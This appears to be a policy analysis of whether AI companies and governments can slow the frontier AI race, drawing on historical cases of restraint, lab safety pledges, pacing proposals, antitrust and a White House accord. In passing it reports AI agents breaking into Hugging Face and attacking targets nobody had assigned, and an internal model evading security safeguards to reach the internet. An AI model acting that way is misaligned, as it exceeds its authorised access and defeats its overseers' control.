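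Other countries had less reason to join, so the treaty added an incentive by banning trade in the chemicals between members and non-members. Suppose a country saves $10 million a year by staying out but loses $1 million in trade for every country that has joined. It does better outside if there are five members, but gains $40 million by joining if there are 50. Such a penalty turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and *Earth stewardship* attributes the treaty's success partly to this threat. Richer countries also helped poorer ones comply through a fund that had received nearly $5.1 billion by May 2023.

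Cheating was hard to hide because CFCs collect in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. It is less certain how much of the long decline the treaty caused, because some countries had begun to cut earlier and companies had substitutes to sell.

### Nuclear weapons and missile defences

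In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan gave up work that could have led to a bomb.

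Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they gained access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five countries that had already tested a bomb promised to pursue disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure nuclear material and check that nobody diverts it to weapons. They can do this because producing material for a bomb usually requires large, distinctive plants.

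The system has failed several times. Iraq ran a secret programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and after its discovery the agency sought wider powers to look for undeclared ones. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The treaty is also not the only reason there are few nuclear states, because many countries relied on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan hard to stop their weapons programmes. Kennedy's figures were a warning, and nobody can tell how many countries would have built a bomb without a treaty.

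The treaty also restrained newcomers far more than the leaders. The American and Soviet arsenals kept growing for years after it took effect. An equivalent AI agreement would keep other countries from building frontier models while the current leaders continued to race.

The United States and the Soviet Union did restrain each other in missile defense. If one side built a shield against missiles, the other could build more missiles to get through it, and both would spend heavily without becoming safer. In a 1972 treaty they agreed to defend no more than two sites each, later cut to one, with at most 100 interceptor missiles at a site. They checked on each other by satellite and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. In 1983 the Americans spotted a large radar in Siberia that broke the treaty. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and tore the radar down.

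The treaty on missile defences lasted 30 years, but neither side gave up much at first. Interceptors in 1972 were so limited that the United States shut down its only site in 1976, within months of completing it. By 2001 the technology had improved, the Soviet Union was gone, and President George W. Bush wanted protection against smaller hostile states. He gave the required six months' notice, and the treaty ended in June 2002.

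### Human germline editing

*Germline editing* changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, and those changes can pass to all later generations. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made it much easier after 2012. In 2015 a group of prominent scientists called for a voluntary halt to using germline editing to produce children. *Trust in Science* notes that some of them had led the call for a pause in the 1970s, and that they presented Asilomar as a precedent. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) calls Asilomar's reputation as a model of scientific self-regulation "near-mythic".

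In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, partly because there were already safe ways to keep the babies from being infected. Several American researchers had known of his plans but not made them public. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and revealed that a third edited child had been born. China then made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. The organisers of an international summit in 2023 still considered the practice unacceptable, but by 2025 American start-ups were raising money for research that might lead to it.

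Grace finds this case notable because countries have held back without a formal agreement, even though editing could make them more competitive. For now, they give up very little, because parents who carry a serious genetic disease can usually screen their embryos, and a government that wanted cleverer citizens would not know which genes to edit and would have to wait 20 years for the results. He Jiankui broke the norm, but this directly affected only three children, and the authorities had time to punish him and change the law.

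### Mirror bacteria

All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" sugars. A *mirror bacterium* would reverse both. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that on 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, published a 299-page report on the danger and called for a halt to attempts to create such an organism. At least one of the 38, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

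Mirror bacteria were thought to be at least a decade away. Participants at a 2025 conference marking Asilomar's anniversary signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. But Britain's main research funder only added the subject to its guidance on research that could be misused, and a biosecurity expert said in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* that he was disappointed not to see an immediate moratorium. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for government action.

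In February 2026 the World Health Organization also warned that mirror life could cause catastrophic harm, according to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026). BBC Science Focus reported that a month later the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing, because laboratories had built several mirror parts, including enzymes.

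Researchers give up unusually little by not creating mirror bacteria. Mirror molecules may make longer-lasting medicines, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror bacterium, and no company depends on selling one. Restraint will become harder if research on ordinary artificial cells makes a mirror cell easy to build, because many more people would then have to comply with a halt.

### Resisted temptations

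AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, looks for cases in which someone had a strong incentive to pursue a technology and did not. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists many candidates, but its researchers had investigated only three in detail:

- **Geoengineering.** Particles in the upper atmosphere could reflect sunlight and prevent $1–10 trillion a year of damage from global warming, at a cost of $1–10 billion. Scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments.
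- **Nuclear power.** Italy banned it, and safety rules in the United States made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- **Challenge trials.** Infecting volunteers on purpose might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Researchers did not run such a trial until several vaccines had won approval in other ways.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes much of this restraint to social norms backed by regulation. A drug company that violated medical ethics by infecting volunteers might not survive the scandal. Regulators also have an incentive to be cautious, since people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for refusing something useful. Limits on the use of nuclear power also slow its development, because companies that build fewer plants learn less about building them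 cheaply.

These norms can be fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years.

The group mainly doubts whether anyone in its cases had a strong incentive to go ahead. A faster vaccine would have been worth trillions of dollars to the world, but Pfizer could not have charged for most of that value. Much the same is true of cleaner air from nuclear power. A society that passes up a benefit nobody could have sold shows much less restraint than the benefit's total value suggests.

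### Does frontier AI resemble the successes?

The six cases of restraint differ in ways that affect how hard each was to achieve. The entries below are rough judgments.

| | Number of actors | Prize for going ahead | Substitutes | Ease of checking | Visibility of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small field, largely with one funder | Large, but years away | Safer experiments | Moderate | None |
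| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Few large producers, many countries | Modest | Good | High | High |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Dozens of capable countries | Large | An ally's protection | Fairly high | Very high |
| Missile defences | Two | Small in 1972 | More missiles | High | Low |
| Germline editing | Many laboratories and clinics | Small so far | Embryo screening | Low | Moderate |
| Mirror bacteria | Few laboratories | Small | Mirror molecules | Low | None |

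Having few developers makes restraint easier in AI. Only a few companies can train frontier models, fewer than the number of countries that could have built a nuclear bomb. But these companies have separate investors and operate under rival governments, whereas the DNA researchers mostly depended on the same funder.

The biggest difference between AI and the earlier cases is how much developers could gain. AI Impacts noted that the benefits people passed up in its cases were large even compared with the roughly $100 billion the world was then spending on AI each year. But the trillion-dollar valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic suggest a much larger gain, and the companies' owners could keep much of it. Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, told Grace in 2015 that commercial pressure would already make a voluntary agreement like Asilomar harder to reach. Frontier AI developers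 face far more of that pressure than biologists did then.

Grace replies that a technology likely to kill its makers is worth little to them. In her example, a player loses 1 by building weapons, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. If anyone builds, though, there is a chance *q* that both players lose 10 instead. A lone builder can expect 9 − 20*q*, which is positive only if *q* is below 45%. If the rival builds, a player can expect −1 − 10*q* from building too and −10 from staying out, so building is better until *q* reaches 90%. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below 45% and a stag hunt between 45% and 90%, and above 90% neither player gains by building.

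At a 5% risk, the typical estimate in the 2022 survey of researchers, these figures would give a prisoner's dilemma. Grace stresses that the figures are invented and that extinction would be far worse than losing 10, which would lower both thresholds. Still, the argument would persuade only developers who believe the danger is high and count the full loss. In another of her models, a player facing a reckless rival does best by putting all its effort into safety, because the rival's AI also gets half the safety benefit. This assumes the rival uses the research.

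Existing models and specialised systems are partial substitutes for superintelligence. They could provide many of the benefits people want, much as mirror molecules can provide medicines without mirror life, but not whatever military or commercial lead superintelligence might bring. A company that hopes for that lead would not accept them as a replacement, whereas DuPont could sell its customers a different refrigerant and keep its business.

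People disagree most about whether inspectors could check that AI developers were obeying limits. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centres, which, like nuclear plants, are hard to hide. But AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. An inspector might have to look inside the computers to tell the two apart, and proposals for doing so are still at an early stage.

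Some of the harm from AI is visible, as when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies. Such incidents can matter for decades. AI Impacts found that opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and opponents of challenge trials still cite the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which American doctors left black men untreated. But the public's reaction is hard to steer, and a break-in demonstrates the danger of extinction much less clearly than Hiroshima demonstrated the danger of nuclear war. Restraint doesn't strictly require visible harm, since the scientists at Asilomar acted without any, but they had to wait only seven months.

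These cases show that people don't always build whatever they can. They are weaker evidence that the AI race could stop, because none of them involved leading competitors giving up a prize that each thought was both enormous and close. The countries that declined to build nuclear weapons came nearest to doing this, but many had a powerful ally to protect them.

Restraint on AI may also have to be more complete. Nine nuclear states is far better than 20, and three gene-edited children are far better than thousands. But AI Impacts notes that if a single AI system could endanger everyone, restraint as successful as that on nuclear technology would not be enough. Grace makes a similar point using a laboratory that lets an organism escape about once a month. Precautions that halve the rate would prevent half the illness from a mild germ, but would gain only about a month if the first escape would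 end civilisation.

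## Have AI companies slowed down together?

The leading AI companies have not yet agreed on a limit that binds them all. They have promised several times since 2023 to be careful, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their work.

### The first promises

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included letting outside experts test new models and protecting each model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run a copy of the model. Nine more companies later made the same commitments, none of which was to slow down.

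Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the companies on how well they had kept these promises. The average was a little over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores covered only what companies had made public, and companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail, so some of those that scored zero may have had protections they didn't disclose.

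At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries went further. Each promised to publish a safety framework defining the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. On paper, each company was promising to stop even if its rivals did not. But each set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them. Even the simpler commitments caused disputes. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was meeting them.

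### Escape clauses

Under most of the frameworks, a company lists dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests each new model for them. It promises stronger safeguards once a model has them. Some companies also explain when they would loosen those safeguards.

OpenAI added such a provision in April 2025, which allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar clause since 2024. Like a lab in the two-lab game, Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would be small once a reckless rival had created it.

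Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards had not kept up. In February 2026 it replaced this commitment with a policy that separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

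Under these clauses, one company's risky release gives a second company grounds to loosen its safeguards, and a third can then point to the second. OpenAI's duty to announce any change would probably slow this down, because critics could object in time. A conditional promise that a company will keep may also be better than an unconditional one that it would break under pressure. But Anthropic's old policy was the clearest case of a frontier developer bound to stop regardless of its rivals, and the company dropped it within three years, before it ever had to pause.

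### OpenAI stops twice

In 2026 the first real interruptions followed accidents. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would pause some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. In a second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI did this because an internal model had got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

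When training resumed, OpenAI's frontier models no longer had live internet access, and the company had built a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

These pauses show that a frontier developer can stop alone, at least for eleven days. OpenAI did not wait for a treaty or for its rivals, and it accepted falling somewhat behind them. But fixing the fault was in OpenAI's own interest whatever its rivals did, because a model that escapes its test environment can damage its maker's systems and expose the company to lawsuits. Both pauses were short, and the second ended once the company had better containment. They are good evidence that developers will stop for an accident, but much weaker evidence that they would stop for a danger that had not yet appeared.

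### The plan of 12 September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* between OpenAI's two pauses, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying their faults. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI development, and because a swarm of agents in the Hugging Face break-in had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

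He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step on its own. The second step requires the other companies to take part, and Amodei thought some forms of it would also need the government's help to be legal.

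Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI builds the Grok models, backed the call that same Saturday (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*), and so did Demis Hassabis. Within nine hours, the heads of four leading developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The four did not include Meta or any Chinese company.

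Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and made one specific promise, that OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The endorsements were much vaguer about speed. Amodei's plan gave no rate of progress and no date for slowing down, and he wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. A company could therefore endorse the plan and continue at the same speed without breaking any promise.

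### "Slow down, then"

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the bluntest reply. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, summarized it as telling the companies to slow down and stop asking for anything in return. Two days after the essay, Sacks told Bloomberg that a company has a basic duty to make its own products safe, and that the companies seemed to be offering safety in exchange for exemptions from antitrust and liability law. But he accepted narrower measures, such as standards for independent audits, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site.

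Sacks thought ordinary law would discipline companies enough, since they can be sued for releasing unsafe products. He also thought the fear was excessive, and told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

His challenge has some force. A company that asks everyone to slow down can at least slow down a little itself, and what it gives up shows how sincere it is. But even a sincere developer in a race may refuse to slow down alone. Liability also works badly for the largest dangers. The most a company can lose in court is everything it owns, which may be a small fraction of the damage, and after a real catastrophe there might be no court. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls liability a vital tool that is not enough on its own. Amodei did not ask to escape liability, and he wrote in his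 November essay that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued.

Altman partly agreed with Sacks. He welcomed the idea of a federal law but said OpenAI did not need to wait for one, or for an antitrust exemption, before working on safety.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have kept their promise about evaluators better than any of their other promises. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now had access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company has also brought in the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

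OpenAI followed in mid-November with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works on an agreed part of the company's activities. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication, as it explained in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

Amodei compares such evaluators with the supervisors who work inside some banks. Bank supervisors have government backing, whereas a company that invited its evaluators can presumably ask them to leave when the agreement ends. METR's staff can find out whether a company is doing what it promised and tell others, but they cannot order anyone to stop a training run.

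Even so, evaluators make it harder for a company to race in secret, which is why Fudenberg and Koh recommended them. METR has already published an estimate, based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff, that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. No outsider could have measured this. METR thought much of the speedup came from AI's own help, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

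But the evaluators do not yet have a joint limit to check. They can report whether Anthropic and OpenAI are each keeping their own promises, and those promises differ.

### Anthropic's delays

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which for the first time gave figures for a slowdown. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, and might wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company had also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment.

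Two further delays concerned models that Anthropic had already trained. It held back the general release of some new models until it had better *classifiers*, the programs that detect attempts at misuse. It also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model and strengthened its monitoring.

The last measure was an experiment aimed at recursive self-improvement. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

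Amodei says none of this followed an accident, which makes it better evidence of willingness to slow down than OpenAI's pauses were. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, a six-week delay used up almost half its lead.

It is harder to tell whether the delay changed much inside the company. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would now use its computing power for later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone would expose any deception about such a public promise. The evaluators may be able to settle the question. For now, the transfer of 100 people is probably more convincing evidence of a change than the pause, because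 they would otherwise have been making the models more powerful.

Investors did not seem to mind the six-week delay. Anthropic had listed its shares eleven days before the announcement, raising $81 billion, and ABC News reported that they rose 15.9% on the day. Shares rise for many reasons, and a six-week delay is not a halt, but the rise counts against the idea that investors punish any company that slows down at all.

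### Why a two-week wait gains so little

Amodei compares a waiting period with a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a computer model built by the AI Futures Project. The model simulates how AI speeds up research and how that research improves AI, and it estimates when AI will reach milestones such as artificial superintelligence (ASI). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the project's own estimates for two earlier milestones.

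| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI can fully automate AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

The delays are short because the company's staff keep doing research during the wait, with help from the best model that has already finished its own wait. That model is only slightly worse than the new one.

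Suppose, as an invented example, that AI improves so quickly that the speed of research doubles every 100 days. A lab that must wait 14 days before using each new model then works at about 91% of full speed, so it loses roughly nine days in every 100. With a 60-day wait, it works at about 66%. The losses build up from one model to the next, so the total delay can be longer than the wait.

A fixed wait also has more effect as progress accelerates. If the speed of research doubled every 30 days, a model 14 days old would allow research at only 72% of full speed. In that sense, the comparison with a control rod is fair. But very fast progress may last only months, leaving little time for the lost days to add up.

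In September, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. Gould and Bostock found that a 60-day wait gains about two days for each day of waiting. If that ratio held for longer waits, gaining one year would require waiting almost six months. An earlier proposal from the AI Futures Project would have allowed only AIs at least nine months old to assist with research.

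The six-week delay to pretraining gains even less by this measure. Lifland estimates the gain at two or three days, though he thinks the model's figure is slightly low. Anthropic's other research continues, so much of the progress that would have gone into the new AI model still happens. Anthropic might lose up to six weeks of its lead over OpenAI, but the delay hardly changes when somebody builds a dangerous system.

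All these figures depend on how strongly AI speeds up AI research, which nobody can measure well. Lifland calls his estimates the middle of a very wide range. They are also generous in some respects, because they assume that the company applies the wait to successive models throughout the period of rapid progress, while Anthropic has promised only an experiment. If Anthropic waits alone, its rivals will not be slowed.

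A waiting period would need rules about what counts as a new model. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that a developer send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of a model's exact weights. For a fixed number of days, the developer could use that version only for safety tests. The developer could keep training in the meantime, since a ban on training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. The auditor would not need to see the weights, so the check would reveal few secrets to a rival.

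Lifland supports waiting periods but would prefer to limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Amodei is more enthusiastic about blocking new models until their safeguards are good enough, because this gives companies a reason to invent better ones. But somebody has to judge when safeguards are good enough, and Lifland thinks the science of measuring such risks is still too weak to avoid disputes. A limit on computing power is cruder but leaves less room for dispute.

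### What came out that autumn

The companies went on releasing models at a rapid rate after their leaders had endorsed a slower pace.

| Date in 2026 | Restraint | New models |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | The heads of four developers endorse slowing down | |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | |
| 28 October | | Google gives selected users Gemini 4 Carbon |
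| By 18 November | | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are available |
| 18 November | | Google releases Gemini 4 Neon |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces its delays | |

In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis counted Gemini 4 Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and, despite its pause, released an improved version within eleven weeks.

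This does not show that anyone broke a promise. Companies train and test models before releasing them, so some of the work on these models happened before 12 September. A slowdown that began that day might not affect release dates until 2027. More frequent releases can also mean that each model is a smaller improvement on the last.

Measurements of ability are a better guide, and they do not show a slowdown either. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reported on 20 November that the length of the software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Anthropic's rate of improvement had doubled in a year. Even if a company working at twice its old speed stopped completely for six weeks, it would make about 1.8 times as much progress that year as in a year at its old speed, and Anthropic stopped only one part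 of its work.

### Too little

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, found the 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that an AI nobody can stop is six generations of models away. Even if all progress ceased during each wait, humanity would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. This is more than twice Gould and Bostock's figure because they assume that progress continues during the waits.

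He also objects that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone but adopts only 14. He argues that a company that may be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do.

Amodei says he thinks AI can be made safe, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated the reasoning with invented numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly and a 60% chance when somebody else does, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. The argument depends on Anthropic being right that it is the safer developer, and it leaves out the possibility that a halt by Anthropic would persuade others to stop.

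Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a way to test that possibility. One company would halt its capabilities research and invite the others to follow. If they did not, it would resume. During the halt, its researchers would work on alignment and existing products, so the company would not have to lay them off. In a stag hunt this could be well worth trying, because the company would risk only a limited part of its lead and might end the race. Irving admits that the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really responding. A rival that expected the halt to be temporary could also wait for it to end.

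Anthropic may intend to make its serious pause later. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) infers from the company's behaviour that it wants to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead to work on alignment. CA23 accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, but expects its lead by then to be less than a month. If so, Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead may never take effect.

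### Or too convenient

Other critics feared that the companies would gain too much from slowing down. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes technology leaders who resented the idea that companies could not ensure safety on their own. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, warned of a cartel of large labs. A closely related charge is regulatory capture, in which the biggest firms seek rules that favour them. A company worth $1 trillion can easily provide offices and staff time for a team of evaluators, but a start-up may not be able to.

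Three points partly answer this objection. The proposals apply to frontier developers, so a law could exempt smaller firms until they reach the frontier. Slowing only the leaders would also help those behind to catch up. And Amodei opposes a federal law that would stop states from setting stricter rules, which someone seeking weak regulation would be unlikely to do.

The suspicion of a cartel is harder to answer, because companies could benefit from a joint slowdown even if they agreed to it in good faith. Developers spend enormous sums to keep up with each other. If they all slowed down, they could spend less on the next model and keep selling the current one. An agreement that protected the public from a catastrophe could therefore also protect the companies from competition. It matters a good deal who sets the limits, because companies might choose a pace that suits their profits, whereas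 a public agency at least has to answer to other people.

### The antitrust obstacle

American law makes it risky for the companies to agree to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts consider agreements between competitors to limit output among the worst of these, and customers who prove that such an agreement harmed them can recover three times their losses.

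Good intentions are a poor defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings, but the court held that nobody may defend such an agreement by claiming that competition is harmful. In 1969 the government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that would reduce pollution, and the companies settled by promising not to. An agreement to slow AI would be similar in form, though a court might well see a difference, since the carmakers' delay harmed the public and an AI slowdown would be meant to protect it.

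The law allows each company to slow down by itself, as Anthropic did, and allows companies to ask the government jointly for regulation. They can usually share information about threats and security flaws. Legal difficulties begin when one company tells another, "We will wait 60 days if you will," even though such a promise could let two labs in a stag hunt both slow down.

Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety. On 18 September, six days after his essay, people who subscribe to chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI sued the four companies. They argued that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

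The subscribers have to show that the companies agreed on something, which is difficult. Courts have generally held that similar behaviour is not enough by itself, and several chief executives publicly praising the same essay is weak evidence of a secret deal. The autumn's releases also help the defence, since it is hard to argue that a slowdown is hurting customers when Google has brought out four models in seven weeks. But even a weak case can discourage companies from talking to each other, because their lawyers have to consider how a jury would interpret any conversation about speed.

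For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about a formal exemption from antitrust law. Most opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could, for example, state in advance which kinds of safety discussion they would not challenge. That would probably be enough for shared tests and incident reports, but private customers could still sue over a joint limit on training.

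Antitrust law only partly explains why the companies have not done more. Anthropic could lawfully have adopted a 60-day wait by itself, and any rival could have matched the 14 days. But the companies cannot safely make their restraint depend on each other's. A law requiring every developer to wait would avoid this problem, because companies obeying the same law have not made an agreement with each other.

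## Have governments been able to slow the race?

No major government has passed a law that makes every developer wait. Governments have signed declarations, collected voluntary promises and passed laws about testing and disclosure. The main binding measure that slows frontier development is the American restriction on chip exports, which is meant to slow China.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Its declaration had 28 signatories, including the United States and China, and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. At Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to work towards shared thresholds for severe risks. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a broader statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined.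 Vice President JD Vance warned against too much regulation, while the British government wanted more on global governance and national security. Anthropic asked for the next summit to treat the risks with much more urgency. The declaration from that summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", which MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, considered close to the Trump administration's position. None of these declarations commits a government to limit AI development.

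### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, seventeen days after Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six leaders as Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for all AI, and he ordered federal agencies to start using it that day.

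Under the accord, a company that trains frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company also checks the controls.
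4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The White House AI safety accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the six companies already followed several of its recommendations, and that such controls do not always work, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

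All four layers concern how carefully a company works. A company could follow all of them and still train its next model as fast as its computers allowed.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks said it showed the companies "accepting responsibility". Karpf (2026) had already asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

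The accord fits the administration's general approach. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. In June, Trump had signed an executive order under which developers voluntarily share advanced models with the government. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, that this was a step in the right direction but that the government needed the power to block dangerous releases. In August, the White House met the leading companies to settle how it would handle frontier models. It did not publish the rules, which annoyed smaller developers, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

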